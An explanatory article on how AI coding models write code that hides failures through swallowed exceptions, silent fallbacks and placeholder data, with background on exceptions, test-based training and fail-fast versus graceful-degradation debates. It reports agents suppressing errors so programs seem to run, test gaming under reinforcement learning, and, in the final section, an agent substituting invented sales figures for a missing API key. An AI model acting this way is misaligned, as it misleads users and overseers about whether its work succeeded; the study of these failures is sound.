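# Silent fallbacks, placeholder data and swallowed exceptions in AI-written code

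## Background: how programs report errors and how coding models are trained

AI coding models are language models that write and change computer programs. Some of the code they produce appears to work only because it hides its failures. The program may catch an error and not report it, which programmers call swallowing the exception. It may switch to a substitute value or a simpler method without notice, which is called a silent fallback. Or it may show placeholder data, meaning sample or invented values, where real data should be. The page still loads and the figures look plausible, so the user sees no sign that part of the program has failed.

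### Exceptions

A program consists largely of functions, which are named blocks of instructions that other parts of the program can call. A function that converts prices might call a second function to look up an exchange rate, then multiply the price by that rate. If the lookup fails, the second function has no rate to return. Many programming languages handle this with exceptions. Dev.java's *What Is an Exception?*, part of the official tutorial for the Java language, defines an exception as an event that disrupts the normal flow of a program's instructions. The function in which the error occurs creates an object that records the type of error and the state of the program at that moment, and normal execution stops there. Java programmers say the function "throws" the exception, and Python programmers say it "raises" the exception.

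The runtime system, the software that runs the program, then searches for a handler, a block of code written to deal with that type of error. It looks first in the function that failed, then in the function that called it, and so on back along the chain of calls, which programmers call the call stack. If it finds a matching handler, the exception stops there and the program continues from that point. If it finds none, the program terminates. A Python program that ends this way prints a traceback, which shows the programmer what failed and where. The last line gives the type of error and some detail, and the lines above it trace the chain of calls that led to the error.

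To catch an exception in Python, a programmer puts the lines that might fail under the word `try` and the lines that handle the failure under the word `except`. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that the program runs the lines under `try`, and if one of them raises an exception, it skips the rest. If the exception matches the type named after `except`, the program runs the lines under `except` and continues after them. The `try` block also covers failures inside any function that it calls, even indirectly, so a single `try` near the start of a chain of calls can catch errors from hundreds of functions.

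The programmer decides what the handler does next. It can try again, as in an example in the Python documentation that keeps prompting the user until they type a valid whole number. It can log the error, which means writing a line to a record that developers can read later, but logging alone does not signal the error to the calling function. To do that, the handler can re-raise the exception, which passes it up the chain of callers so that they can respond too. It can also raise a new exception with a clearer message, such as "Failed to open database", and attach the original as the cause.

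The type named after `except` determines which exceptions a handler catches. Python's `Exception` matches almost everything, and a handler that uses it is a broad catch. The documentation recommends naming the expected types as specifically as possible and letting unexpected exceptions propagate. With a broad catch, the most common pattern is to print or log the exception and then re-raise it.

Dev.java makes a related distinction between failures a program should anticipate and mistakes in the program itself. A well-written application should anticipate a missing file by notifying the user and perhaps asking for another name. An empty value where a file name belongs usually points to a mistake in the program. The program could catch the resulting exception, but it probably makes more sense to fix the mistake. Java enforces part of this distinction. A program will not compile unless it catches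 exceptions of the foreseeable kind or declares that they may occur. Python has no such requirement.

### An exchange-rate lookup

The following Python function fetches an exchange rate from an outside service over the internet. An online shop might use it to show a customer in Berlin the euro price of an item listed in dollars.

```python
def get_rate(source, target):
    response = requests.get(RATE_SERVICE,
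                            params={"from": source, "to": target},
                            timeout=5)
    response.raise_for_status()
    return response.json()["rate"]
```

The function takes two currencies, sends them to the service and waits up to five seconds for a response. The `raise_for_status` line raises an exception if the service responds with an error code, and the last line returns the rate from the response.

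Suppose the service is down. The call to `requests.get` raises an exception and the remaining lines never run. Since `get_rate` contains no handler, the exception passes to its caller, perhaps a function that works out the price to display, and then to that function's caller. If nothing catches it, the program stops with a traceback that points to the failed request. This follows the fail-fast rule, under which a program should stop and report an error at the point where it first detects it.

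The second version wraps the same lines in a `try` block.

```python
def get_rate(source, target):
    try:
        response = requests.get(RATE_SERVICE,
                                params={"from": source, "to": target},
                                timeout=5)
        response.raise_for_status()
        return response.json()["rate"]
    except Exception:
        return 1.0
```

This version never crashes.

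### Default values, tests and stand-ins

The 1.0 in the last line is a default value, which a program uses when it has no other. Defaults are an ordinary part of programming. For example, a text editor has to open with some font size before the user has chosen one.

Programmers check their code with automated tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. A unit test checks one small piece, often a single function, on its own. An integration test checks that several pieces work together correctly. For instance, it might run the price display, the rate lookup and the outside service (or a test copy of it) together.

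A unit test of `get_rate` should not depend on whether the service is up or on the current exchange rate. The programmer therefore replaces the service with a stand-in object that always returns 0.92, and the test checks that the function returns 0.92. The software writer Martin Fowler sorted such stand-ins into several categories in *Mocks Aren’t Stubs* (2007). A stub gives preset responses and, according to Fowler's definitions as reproduced in *Breaking the dependency, Interaction testing*, usually does not respond to anything outside what the programmer set up for the test. A mock also checks that it receives the expected calls, so a test can fail because the code requested the wrong currency, even if the returned number was correct. A fake works, but takes a shortcut that makes it unsuitable for production, the live system that real users depend on. The usual example is a database that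 exists only in the computer's memory.

In everyday speech, "mock" means any of these stand-ins for a real component. "Stub" has a second meaning, which *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, a catalogue of testing terms, includes: a temporary stand-in for code nobody has written yet. All of these objects are legitimate in a test, because everyone who reads the test knows what they are, but they mislead in production code, where a customer who sees a price based on 0.92 will assume it uses today's rate.

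### How developers train coding models

Training begins with pretraining. The model starts with random parameters, and developers adjust them using an enormous body of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) says the model learns grammar, the relations between words and general knowledge of the world at this stage. For a coding model, much of the text is existing code. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes a second round of such training on code in 370 programming languages from the hosting site GitHub, along with code reviews and pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a project). Developers can also start from another company's model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026)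 describes how the team continued the pretraining of the open model Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of mostly code.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user requests, so developers next fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers. The Qwen Team screened some of these examples by having an AI agent act as the user, try to run the proposed code and look at the errors. The team then filtered out answers that did not work. Developers also use human ratings, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and the coding model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists both software code and preference data for reinforcement learning.

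Reinforcement learning can also score code by running it. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and software runs each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely in future. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a training recipe in which the model made 64 attempts at each programming problem. Each attempt faced up to 50 tests and earned a reward of 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. This simple test-based reward allows test gaming, where a model satisfies the tests without doing what they were meant to check. Chang and colleagues began reinforcement learning with the rewards they judged hardest to exploit, first on reasoning problems and then on these programming problems, and left the learned reward model until last.

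Larger tasks come from whole software projects. The Qwen Team inserted bugs into working projects and kept only the bugs that made existing tests fail and that disappeared when the team undid the change. The model then has to repair the project. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), at the data company Surge AI, gave partial credit in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Their reward was the share of target checks that the code passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke a test of something that had worked before. The Cursor Research Team added to the test score with rewards for coding style and communication, and subtracted from it for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

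### Coding agents

Early coding tools only suggested the next few words or lines while a programmer typed. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) defines coding agents as systems built on language models that work directly in a software environment rather than merely generating standalone code. They can read a project's files, run programs and use tools such as a shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands. The user delegates permissions to them, so they can change files and settings as a normal part of the work.

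An agent combines a model with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

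Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to show prices in euros. The model first requests the files that display prices, then writes `get_rate` and a line that calls it, then asks to run the program. The rate service refuses the connection, `get_rate` raises an exception, and Python prints a traceback. The software adds the traceback to the next prompt as text. The model writes an edit to the code, and the software applies it and runs the program again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, perhaps reporting that the shop now shows prices in euros. The message ends the turn, but the main product is often the code that the agent has written or edited on the user's machine.

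Developers train models in the same kind of loop. In the agent stage of *Rufus-Air*, the model had one tool, which ran a shell command and returned the printed output, any error text and the exit code (a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed). An episode could run to hundreds of commands. The tests ran once, on the final state of the project, and the reward was again 1 or 0, with no reward for intermediate steps.

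## Code that swallows errors or substitutes default values

The version of `get_rate` that returns 1.0 is one of several common forms of error-hiding code. After a failure, the calling function may receive nothing, a default value, a success message or the output of a simpler method, depending on the form. It usually cannot tell that anything went wrong.

### Empty handlers

The shortest way to swallow an error is to catch the exception and do nothing with it. In Python, the `pass` statement does nothing, so a handler that contains only `pass` discards the error.

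```python
try:
    send_receipt(order)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If `send_receipt` fails, the program discards the exception's details and runs the next line as if the email had been sent.

Some code leaves out the exception type and uses a bare `except:`, which catches even more. According to the Python documentation, Python has separate exceptions for when a program exits and when a user asks to interrupt it. A bare `except:` catches those too, so a runaway program may keep running after someone presses Ctrl+C to stop it.

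Often a comment gives a reason for the empty handler. *Swallowed Exceptions*, an entry in an online catalogue of flaws in AI-written code, takes its main example from Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research with an optional memory system. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def load_memory(config_path):
    try:
        return Memory.from_config(config_path)
    except Exception:
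        pass  # the agent can run without memory
    return None
```

The intention is reasonable, since the agent does work without a memory. But the function returns `None` both when the user never set up a memory, which is correct, and when the user did set one up but it broke because of a corrupt file, a missing library or a mistake in the code. In the second case, the agent starts normally but remembers nothing, and the user has no idea why. An audit of Hermes Agent found eight start-up steps with handlers like this one, including the step that opens the session database.

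The catalogue's suggested version first checks whether the configuration file exists and returns `None` if it does not. If the file exists, the function tries to load the memory. It catches only a few expected types of error, for which it logs a warning and returns `None`. Other errors propagate. This is a clear improvement, although a caller that receives `None` still cannot tell without checking the log whether the file was missing or the memory failed to load.

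The Daily WTF, a website that publishes examples of bad code, printed a stranger sample. A developer who relied heavily on a language model had produced Python code to check that certain objects were complete. For a missing title, it did the following (shortened here):

```python
if o.title is None:
    logger.error(...)
    try:
        raise ValueError("Missing title in Test object.")
    except ValueError:
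        pass
```

The code logs an error, raises an exception, then immediately catches that exception and discards it. The program would behave the same way without the last four lines. The article's author supposed that someone had told the model to raise an error if a field was missing. The code does raise one, so a reviewer who skims it could easily conclude that the program rejects incomplete objects, but it continues with them. The team never merged any of the developer's code.

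### Default values after a broad catch

When a function has to return a value, `pass` isn't enough, so the exception handler supplies a default, which in `get_rate` is 1.0. Suppose an item costs $100 and a dollar buys 0.92 euros. The correct price is €92, but when the lookup fails the shop charges €100. If a dollar buys 150 yen, the item should cost ¥15,000, but a failed lookup makes the price ¥100, which is less than a dollar.

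An error would be better than either price. If `get_rate` raises an exception, the function that displays prices can catch it and, for example, show the price in dollars or a message asking the customer to try again later. If `get_rate` returns 1.0 instead, the display function gets no signal that the lookup failed. Checking for 1.0 would not reliably detect the failure, because 1.0 is also the correct rate when both currencies are the same, and the euro and the dollar traded at almost exactly that rate in 2022.

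The semipredicate problem occurs when a function signals failure with a value that could also be a valid result. A failure value can mislead even when no successful call could return it. Python's `find` returns the position of one piece of text inside another, or −1 if the text does not occur. A successful search never returns −1, but Python also accepts −1 as the position of the last character in a string. A programmer who forgets to check for −1 and uses it as a position gets the wrong character and no error.

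The broad catch in `get_rate` also hides mistakes in the code itself. Suppose the model misspells `RATE_SERVICE` as `RATE_SERVCE`. Python does not look up a name until it runs the line that contains it, so the program starts normally and raises an exception only when `get_rate` runs. The handler catches the exception and returns 1.0. Or suppose the outside service renames the `rate` field in its responses to `value`. The last line of the `try` block fails, and the function returns 1.0, just as it does when the network is down.

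These failures produce the same output. A network fault may last a few minutes, but the misspelled version returns 1.0 on every call from the day it goes live and never contacts the exchange-rate service.

Catching only `requests.RequestException`, the family of errors that the `requests` library raises when a request goes wrong, would help with part of this. The misspelled name would then stop the program with a traceback. But the function would still return 1.0 during an outage, and the caller could not tell that the request had failed. Exception types also do not perfectly separate outside faults from coding mistakes. If the model misspells the parameter `from` as `form`, the service will probably reject the request with an error code. That raises an exception in the same family as an outage, so the narrower handler catches it.

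An exception handler can be too broad even when it names a fairly specific type. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, includes a repair task on code that loads Python modules (files of code that a program can import). The original code catches `ImportError` and silently falls back. In this task, that is the correct response when Python cannot find a module. But `ImportError` can also result from a circular import, where two files each need the other to finish loading first, and that is a bug that needs fixing. The benchmark's solution catches the narrower `ModuleNotFoundError` instead. Its tests check that a circular import now raises an exception and that a missing module still does not.

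The choice of default affects how soon anyone notices the error. If `get_rate` returned `None`, multiplying a price by it would raise an exception, and the programmer would have to work back from the multiplication to the lookup. An empty list is harder to notice. Code can loop over an empty list of orders and total them without raising an exception, so a sales report run during a database outage shows a day without sales. Similarly, if a function called `is_ready` returns `False` after any error, a typo inside it can make every check fail, and the calling code may wait hours for a service that is already running.

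### Why a log line is often not enough

Many handlers log a message before they return the default. The following function reads the price of an item from the shop's database.

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        rows = db.query("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return rows[0]
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Price lookup failed, using 0")
        return 0
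```

The message is accurate, but it goes to a log file and the caller receives only the 0. If the database connection drops for a second, the shop may give an item away. If the model got the table name wrong and it is really `products`, every lookup fails and every item is free. Sales continue while the log fills with warnings.

A logged warning only helps if someone reads it. Google's *Introduction* to its book on running large computer services divides monitoring output into alerts, which require someone to act at once, tickets, which require someone to act within days, and logs, which are kept for later diagnosis. Google does not expect anyone to read the logs unless something else prompts them to. A crash or a page that fails to load would do so, but a handler that returns 0 prevents both, so nobody has a reason to open the log and find the warning.

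Programs label log messages by severity, and many production systems do not record the lowest level, "debug". *Swallowed Exceptions* therefore counts an error as swallowed if the code logs it only at that level.

In other cases, the code reports the error somewhere the affected person never looks. For DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), researchers at Columbia University built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and recorded what went wrong. One application was a journal with a button that generated a summary of the day's entry. When the summary failed, the code caught the error and logged it in the browser's developer console, which most people other than programmers never open, while the screen kept showing "Generating…".

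Sending error messages directly to people does not guarantee a response either. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital was running a faulty installation of new code on its order router. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails identifying an error, according to the SEC, the US financial regulator. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

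### Defaults for missing keys and attributes

Some code substitutes a default without raising an exception, so there is nothing to catch or log. Python programs often keep data in dictionaries, which pair keys with values. If the response from the exchange-rate service is a dictionary called `data`, `data["rate"]` raises an exception when the key `rate` is missing. The `get` method returns a default value instead. Python has similar shortcuts for attributes, which are named values attached to an object, and for empty values.

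```python
rate = data.get("rate", 1.0)
title = getattr(page, "title", None)
fee = order.shipping_fee or 4.95
```

The `get` method is useful for information that may legitimately be absent, such as a customer's middle name, but an exchange rate is required. If the service renames the field, the line with `get` sets every rate to 1.0, and there is no `except` for a reviewer to search for. The default also doesn't apply when the service sends the key `rate` with a null value, because `get` finds the key and returns `None`.

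The line with `getattr` returns `None` both for a page whose title is `None` and for an object that has no such attribute. The Daily WTF's writer noted this in a comment below the article on the discarded exception, and did not much like it. A missing attribute may mean that the function received the wrong kind of object or that someone mistyped the name. The expression `page.titel` raises an exception the first time it runs, whereas `getattr(page, "titel", None)` returns `None` for every page in the system.

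The `or` in the last line can produce a wrong value even when nothing has failed. Python treats zero, empty text and empty lists as false, and `or` replaces any false value with whatever follows it. If a customer has free shipping, the program correctly reads the fee as 0, then replaces it with 4.95 and charges the customer.

### Success messages after a failed write

Functions that save data often return a status, which the caller uses to decide what to do next.

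```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Could not save order")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

If the database rejects the order, the function still returns "ok". The shop charges the customer's card, empties the basket and shows a confirmation page, but the warehouse never receives the order. This can be harder to repair than a wrong price, because the shop may have no record of which orders are missing. After a currency error, someone can still find the affected orders and recalculate them.

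*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) uses a similar function to illustrate a lack of "failure truthfulness", the property that a program's visible output matches its real success or failure. Parris points out that the function is correct when nothing goes wrong, so the problem exists only when something fails. Parris labels this function "AI-typical" and a version that raises an exception when the database returns nothing "human-typical". Both are illustrations, so the labels are not evidence that AI tends to write one and humans the other.

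AIRA is a set of 15 checks, most of which a program can run on source code. It rates a success message after a critical failure as high severity, a return value that could mean either absence or failure as medium, and scattered fallbacks as low. Parris describes these ratings as heuristic, and they cannot reflect what the code is for. For example, a fallback that sets prices can do far more damage than a false "ok" from a function that saves a user's preferred font size.

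A function can also report success too early, with no handler anywhere in it.

```python
async def save_order(order):
    asyncio.create_task(database.insert(order))
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

Here `create_task` starts the insertion in the background, and the function returns "ok" before the database accepts or rejects it. If the insertion then fails, the exception never reaches the function, which has already returned. Programmers call this "fire and forget". *Swallowed Exceptions* found it in AI-written code alongside the more familiar empty handlers.

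### Simpler methods that take over

A fallback can also replace an entire method. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, gives the example of asking Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. A suitable algorithm is the Louvain method, which treats the wiki as a network of linked pages and looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce.

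Goedecke finds that an agent with a task like this will usually also write a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the Louvain method fails.

```python
def group_pages(pages):
    try:
        return louvain_groups(pages)
    except Exception:
        return alphabetical_groups(pages)
```

Both methods return a list of groups, so the rest of the program works with either. Someone who looks closely may notice that "Algebra" and "Alligator" are in the same group, but checking only that the wiki now has groups won't reveal this. Goedecke warns that a developer may not know whether the Louvain method is working at all.

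A fallback can also bypass rules that the main method follows. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes and revises small programs for a character in the game Minecraft. One program, which dug up gravel to obtain flint, was supposed to use an approved function called `mineBlock` but included a fallback for when that function was unavailable. The fallback called a lower-level digging command directly. This failed, and the fallback kept the failure from reaching the supervising software. The system identified the fallback as unsafe. The revised program uses only `mineBlock` and stops with an error if that function is unavailable.

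Goedecke reports similar habits in Claude Code and Copilot. They give an app a fixed reply to show if its request to a language model fails, and they add a basic keyword check as a fallback for a sophisticated spam detector. Agents may also fill gaps with placeholder data. These are one engineer's observations rather than a count, but they match what DAPLab saw in its test applications, where agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that the program would run.

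Goedecke considers fallbacks a nuisance in changes to an existing product, where a programmer reads the code and can delete them before submitting it. They do more harm in prototypes. A developer trying out an idea typically asks an agent to build it, runs a benchmark and asks for changes, without reading every line. If the benchmark does not record which method produced each result, it may be measuring the fallback.

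Suppose a new spam detector classifies 95 percent of messages correctly, but when it crashes, the code silently falls back to a keyword check that is right 70 percent of the time. If a bug makes the detector crash on every message, the benchmark score is 70 percent, and the developer may abandon the detector without ever having tested it. If it crashes on 40 percent of messages, and these are no harder than the rest, the score is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70, or 85 percent. The developer may then spend days trying to make the detector more accurate, when fixing the crash would raise the score to 95 percent.

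## When a program should stop and when it should carry on

Some fallbacks are good engineering. An online shop that cannot load its personal recommendations should still let customers buy things rather than show them an error page. Programmers argued about which failures should stop a program long before coding models existed.

### Failing fast

Programming textbooks have often recommended defensive coding, which means including as many checks as possible, even ones the calling function has already made, because an extra check can do no harm. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, disagreed because every check adds code that can itself go wrong and so seems to need further checks.

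Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, proposed treating a function call like a contract. In his example, a customer pays a courier 100 francs to deliver a package of no more than 5 kg within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes the customer nothing. In software, a precondition states what the caller must ensure, and a postcondition states what the function must deliver. A broken precondition means the caller has a bug, and a broken postcondition means the function does. Since only one of them is responsible for each condition, the program doesn't need to check it twice.

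On this view, a function fails when it cannot do what its contract requires. Meyer allowed three responses to an exception. The function can try another way to fulfil the contract. It can restore its data to a consistent state and report the failure to its caller. Or, if the exception is a false alarm, such as a signal that the user has resized a window, it can continue. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* notes that false alarms are rare, although this response is the easiest to implement.

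If the contract of `get_rate` is to return the current exchange rate, querying a second exchange-rate service would be another way to fulfil it. Returning 1.0 breaks the contract and hides the failure from the caller. Meyer found a similar problem in a textbook, where the exception handler for a square-root function responded to a negative number by printing a message and returning to the caller as if nothing had happened.

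In *Fail Fast*, Shore (2004) applied the same thinking to a configuration file. A program reads the maximum number of connections from the file. One version returns 10 if the setting is missing, and the other raises an exception that names the setting and the file. Suppose a developer mistypes the setting during an upgrade. With the default, everything seems fine until customers notice unexplained slowdowns, which could take days to trace. With the exception, the program stops at once and the developer fixes the typo in 30 seconds. Shore gives these times as an illustration and did not measure them.

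Shore did not want customers to face crashes, and recommended a single global handler at the top of the program for unexpected exceptions. In a program that processes a batch of transactions, this handler might alert an administrator and move on to the next transaction. Shore advised against catch-all handlers anywhere else, because they stop exceptions from reaching the global one.

Erlang, a language from the telecoms company Ericsson, applies this separation throughout a program. An Erlang program consists of many isolated processes. When a worker process hits an error it cannot correct, it crashes, and a supervisor process restarts it or tries a simpler task. Armstrong (2003), a doctoral thesis by one of the language's designers, calls this "let it crash".

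The slogan applies when the programmer does not know what to do about a failure. If a programmer expects that a file may be missing and knows how to deal with it, Armstrong does not count the missing file as an error, and the code should handle it. Something must also survive the crash to respond to it. In *Let some other process fix the error (Long)* (2003), a message to an Erlang mailing list, Armstrong wrote that the approach does not work in a program with only one process, or where processes share memory that a failing one may have corrupted.

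### Carrying on

Stopping is sometimes more dangerous than carrying on. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software raised an exception while converting a number from one format to another. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception, on the assumption that a random hardware fault had caused it and the other unit could take over. But both units ran the same software, so the same error shut them both down.

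The board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board says that no sensor may stop sending best-effort data. It also asks for more data to go to the ground when a component fails, so it wanted the equipment to carry on without hiding the failure.

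Engineers who run large online services have a milder version of this norm, called graceful degradation. When part of a service fails or becomes overloaded, the rest keeps running but offers less. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of an overloaded search service that searches only part of its data or ranks results with a faster but less accurate method. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that when a system behind a shop's landing page fails, the page still show the content that doesn't depend on it. AWS's *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* describes the choice as much a business matter as a technical one. A payment system might prioritize consistent records, while a real-time application might prioritize availability.

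Rinard, Cadar and colleagues went much further in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004). They built a compiler (software that translates source code into a runnable program) that made programs continue through memory errors. The compiler added code that supplied an invented number when a program tried to read outside the memory it was allowed to use, and discarded the data when the program tried to write there. The team tested this on widely used servers with known memory errors, and all of them kept serving legitimate users, even after attacks that exploited the errors.

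In the email program Mutt, for example, certain rare folder names needed more memory than the program had set aside, which crashed the ordinary version. The modified version cut the name short, so it requested a folder that did not exist. The mail server returned an error that Mutt could already handle, and the user could go on reading mail in other folders.

Rinard and colleagues explained that an error in one request to a server tends to have little effect on the next. They expected the method to suit numerical programs less well, because one wrong value can spread through the whole calculation. They also thought it less appropriate during development, when someone can find and fix the error. They warned that developers who rely on automatic recovery may put less effort into removing bugs.

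### Amazon's argument against fallbacks

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks in systems that run across many machines. It defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result, so retrying a request or sending it to another copy of the same service does not count. Gabrielson wrote in a 2019 blog post of the same title that the article grew out of a 2006 internal Amazon document, "Modes Considered Harmful".

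The main problem with fallbacks is that they rarely run. The failure that triggers one may not occur for months or years, and a bug in the fallback can go unnoticed until then. By that time, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works. Fallbacks are also hard to test, because a realistic test has to reproduce the conditions around the failure, such as an overload across many machines. A fallback is usually worse than the main method in some way, or engineers would use it all the time. It also takes over when the system is already having problems.

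Gabrielson's example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, and the database that held them could not keep up. The team gave each web server a cache, a local store of recently used data. If the cache failed, the server would fall back to querying the database directly.

This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The web servers were all waiting for it, so no pages loaded. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, so they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, the website would have lost only its shipping speeds.

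This is one company's experience, and Gabrielson does not compare outages in systems with and without fallbacks. But Google similarly warns that code for degraded modes often does not work if it never runs. It suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to test that code. Amazon prefers to make the main method more reliable, let the caller handle the error, or deliver data in advance so that no lookup is needed. Where a fallback is essential, Amazon runs it as often as possible in production. For example, a service might run both methods all the time and choose randomly between their results.

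In its advice on graceful degradation, AWS also tells engineers to avoid fallbacks in general. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because leaving a panel off a page takes very little code, whereas Amazon's direct database query was a second way of doing the whole job. AWS does allow default settings when the usual source is unavailable, but it tells engineers to keep them up to date and test them.

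### A test for legitimate fallbacks

These arguments suggest four conditions for a legitimate fallback:

1. The programmer foresaw the failure, and the code names it.
2. The substitute is acceptable to the people who will use the result.
3. The switch is visible to someone who can act on it.
4. Tests cover the fallback path itself, under realistic conditions.

Amazon's shipping-speed fallback met the first two conditions, because the code checked for a failed cache and the database held the correct speeds. It did not meet the fourth, because nobody had tested what would happen if every cache failed at once.

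The third condition does not always require a message to the user. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues write in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* that users may not notice when a Google service enters a degraded mode. That is fine if Google's engineers can see it and the degradation would not affect what the user does. Someone about to pay a price or take a medicine needs to know that the service is degraded.

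A shop's program can carry on when its recommendation service takes too long to respond. The code can catch that specific timeout and show best sellers instead, and the customer loses very little. AWS's *Classifying dependencies as hard or soft* lists a recommendation engine as something a service can continue without, unlike a payment gateway. The shop can label the list "Best sellers" instead of "Recommended for you" and alert an engineer if the fallback runs too often. It can also show best sellers to a small share of visitors every day so that the fallback is used regularly.

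For an exchange rate, 1.0 fails the second condition, but a recent rate might pass. In the next version of `get_rate`, `fetch_rate` contacts the service and saves each rate with the time it arrived.

```python
def get_rate(source, target):
    try:
        rate = fetch_rate(source, target)
    except (requests.ConnectionError, requests.Timeout):
        rate = saved_rates.get((source, target))
        if rate is None or rate.age > MAX_RATE_AGE:
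            raise
        metrics.count("saved_rate_used")
    return rate
```

When the shop cannot reach the service, the function returns the saved rate if it is recent enough. Otherwise it passes on the original exception. If the saved rate is 0.92 and the true rate has since moved to 0.925, a $100 item costs €92 instead of €92.50, an error many shops would accept. The returned object includes the rate's age, so the page can show it, and the count lets an engineer set up an alert.

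This version catches only connection failures and timeouts, so it does not hide misspelled names or parameters. Some outages produce error codes instead, and the function will not use the saved rate for those unless the programmer adds them. The owner also has to choose `MAX_RATE_AGE`, because an hour may be fine for a bookshop but far too long for a currency trader.

A program that calculates a medical dose from body weight should refuse to calculate it when the weight is missing, and ask for the weight. Suppose the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the program uses 70 kg when the weight is missing. A child who weighs 20 kg should receive 300 mg, but the program recommends 1,050 mg. Even if the programmer foresaw the missing weight, logged the default and tested it thoroughly, the fallback would be wrong, because no default weight is safe for every patient.

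Some medical equipment may need to keep running after an error. If a pump loses contact with the hospital's records while delivering a drug, stopping may harm the patient. It may be safer for the pump to sound an alarm and continue at the last rate a nurse confirmed. Clinicians need to decide this for each drug before anyone uses the pump.

### When a model writes the code

The second condition depends on information that a model often lacks. The shop's owner asked an agent to show prices in euros and did not mention outages. Unless other instructions cover this, the model has no information about whether the owner would accept an hour-old rate or prefer to show the price in dollars.

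Armstrong observed that specifications rarely describe what to do when something fails. The rule in the thesis is to raise an exception in these cases, but Armstrong complained that many programmers treat them as an opportunity for "creative guess-work". Armstrong was writing about people, but a model that fills such a gap with 1.0 is also guessing, often with less information about the business. It could instead check with the owner, or let the exception through and mention the open question in its final message.

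An agent can also add a fallback in seconds, while a programmer who has to spend an afternoon on one has a reason to ask whether it is worth having. Someone still has to decide whether the substitute is acceptable, respond to the alerts and maintain the extra code. Gabrielson worried that engineers would forget how their fallbacks worked. If an agent wrote the fallback and nobody read it, no engineer ever knew how it worked. Agents also do much of their work during development, where even Rinard and colleagues saw less reason for a program to continue through its errors.

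Still, many users want code that survives bad input. *Fail Fast and User Interaction* (Shore, 2005) includes an objection from a reader, Dave Kipfer, that if a configuration file lacks several settings, a program that stops at the first one makes the user find and fix them one at a time. Similarly, someone who asks a model to import a list of 10,000 customers probably does not want the import to stop at the first badly formatted phone number. A user who cannot program may have no use for a traceback.

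Code can tolerate bad input without hiding it. Meyer's contracts allow "tolerant" functions, which accept unusual input and handle it as part of their normal behavior. In another mailing-list message, *defensive programming* (2003), Armstrong recommended checking input wherever it is untrusted, such as where a person enters it. Kipfer's program could check every setting first and list all the missing ones in one message. For batch jobs like the customer import, AWS recommends continuing after an individual failure and returning a record of which operations succeeded, which failed and why. The owner might then have 9,988 customers in the database and a list of 12 rows to correct.

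## Invented and placeholder data when the real source fails

The 1.0 in `get_rate` is a single wrong number. A coding agent that cannot reach a data source can also invent a whole dataset, such as a month of sales or a list of customers with names and addresses.

### How a page comes to show invented data

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent for a page showing monthly sales by country. The figures have to come from the company that handles the shop's card payments. Its service requires an API key, a secret string that identifies the account, and only the owner can obtain one. The owner did not mention a key, and the project does not contain one.

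The agent writes a function that requests the figures and puts "your-api-key-here" where the key belongs. When it runs the page, the service rejects the request and Python prints a traceback. No edit to the code can produce a valid key, so the agent could stop and ask the owner for one. Instead, it adds sample figures to the function, which returns them whenever the request fails.

```python
API_KEY = "your-api-key-here"

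SAMPLE_SALES = [
    {"country": "Germany", "orders": 412, "revenue": 18930.50},
    {"country": "France",  "orders": 287, "revenue": 12644.00},
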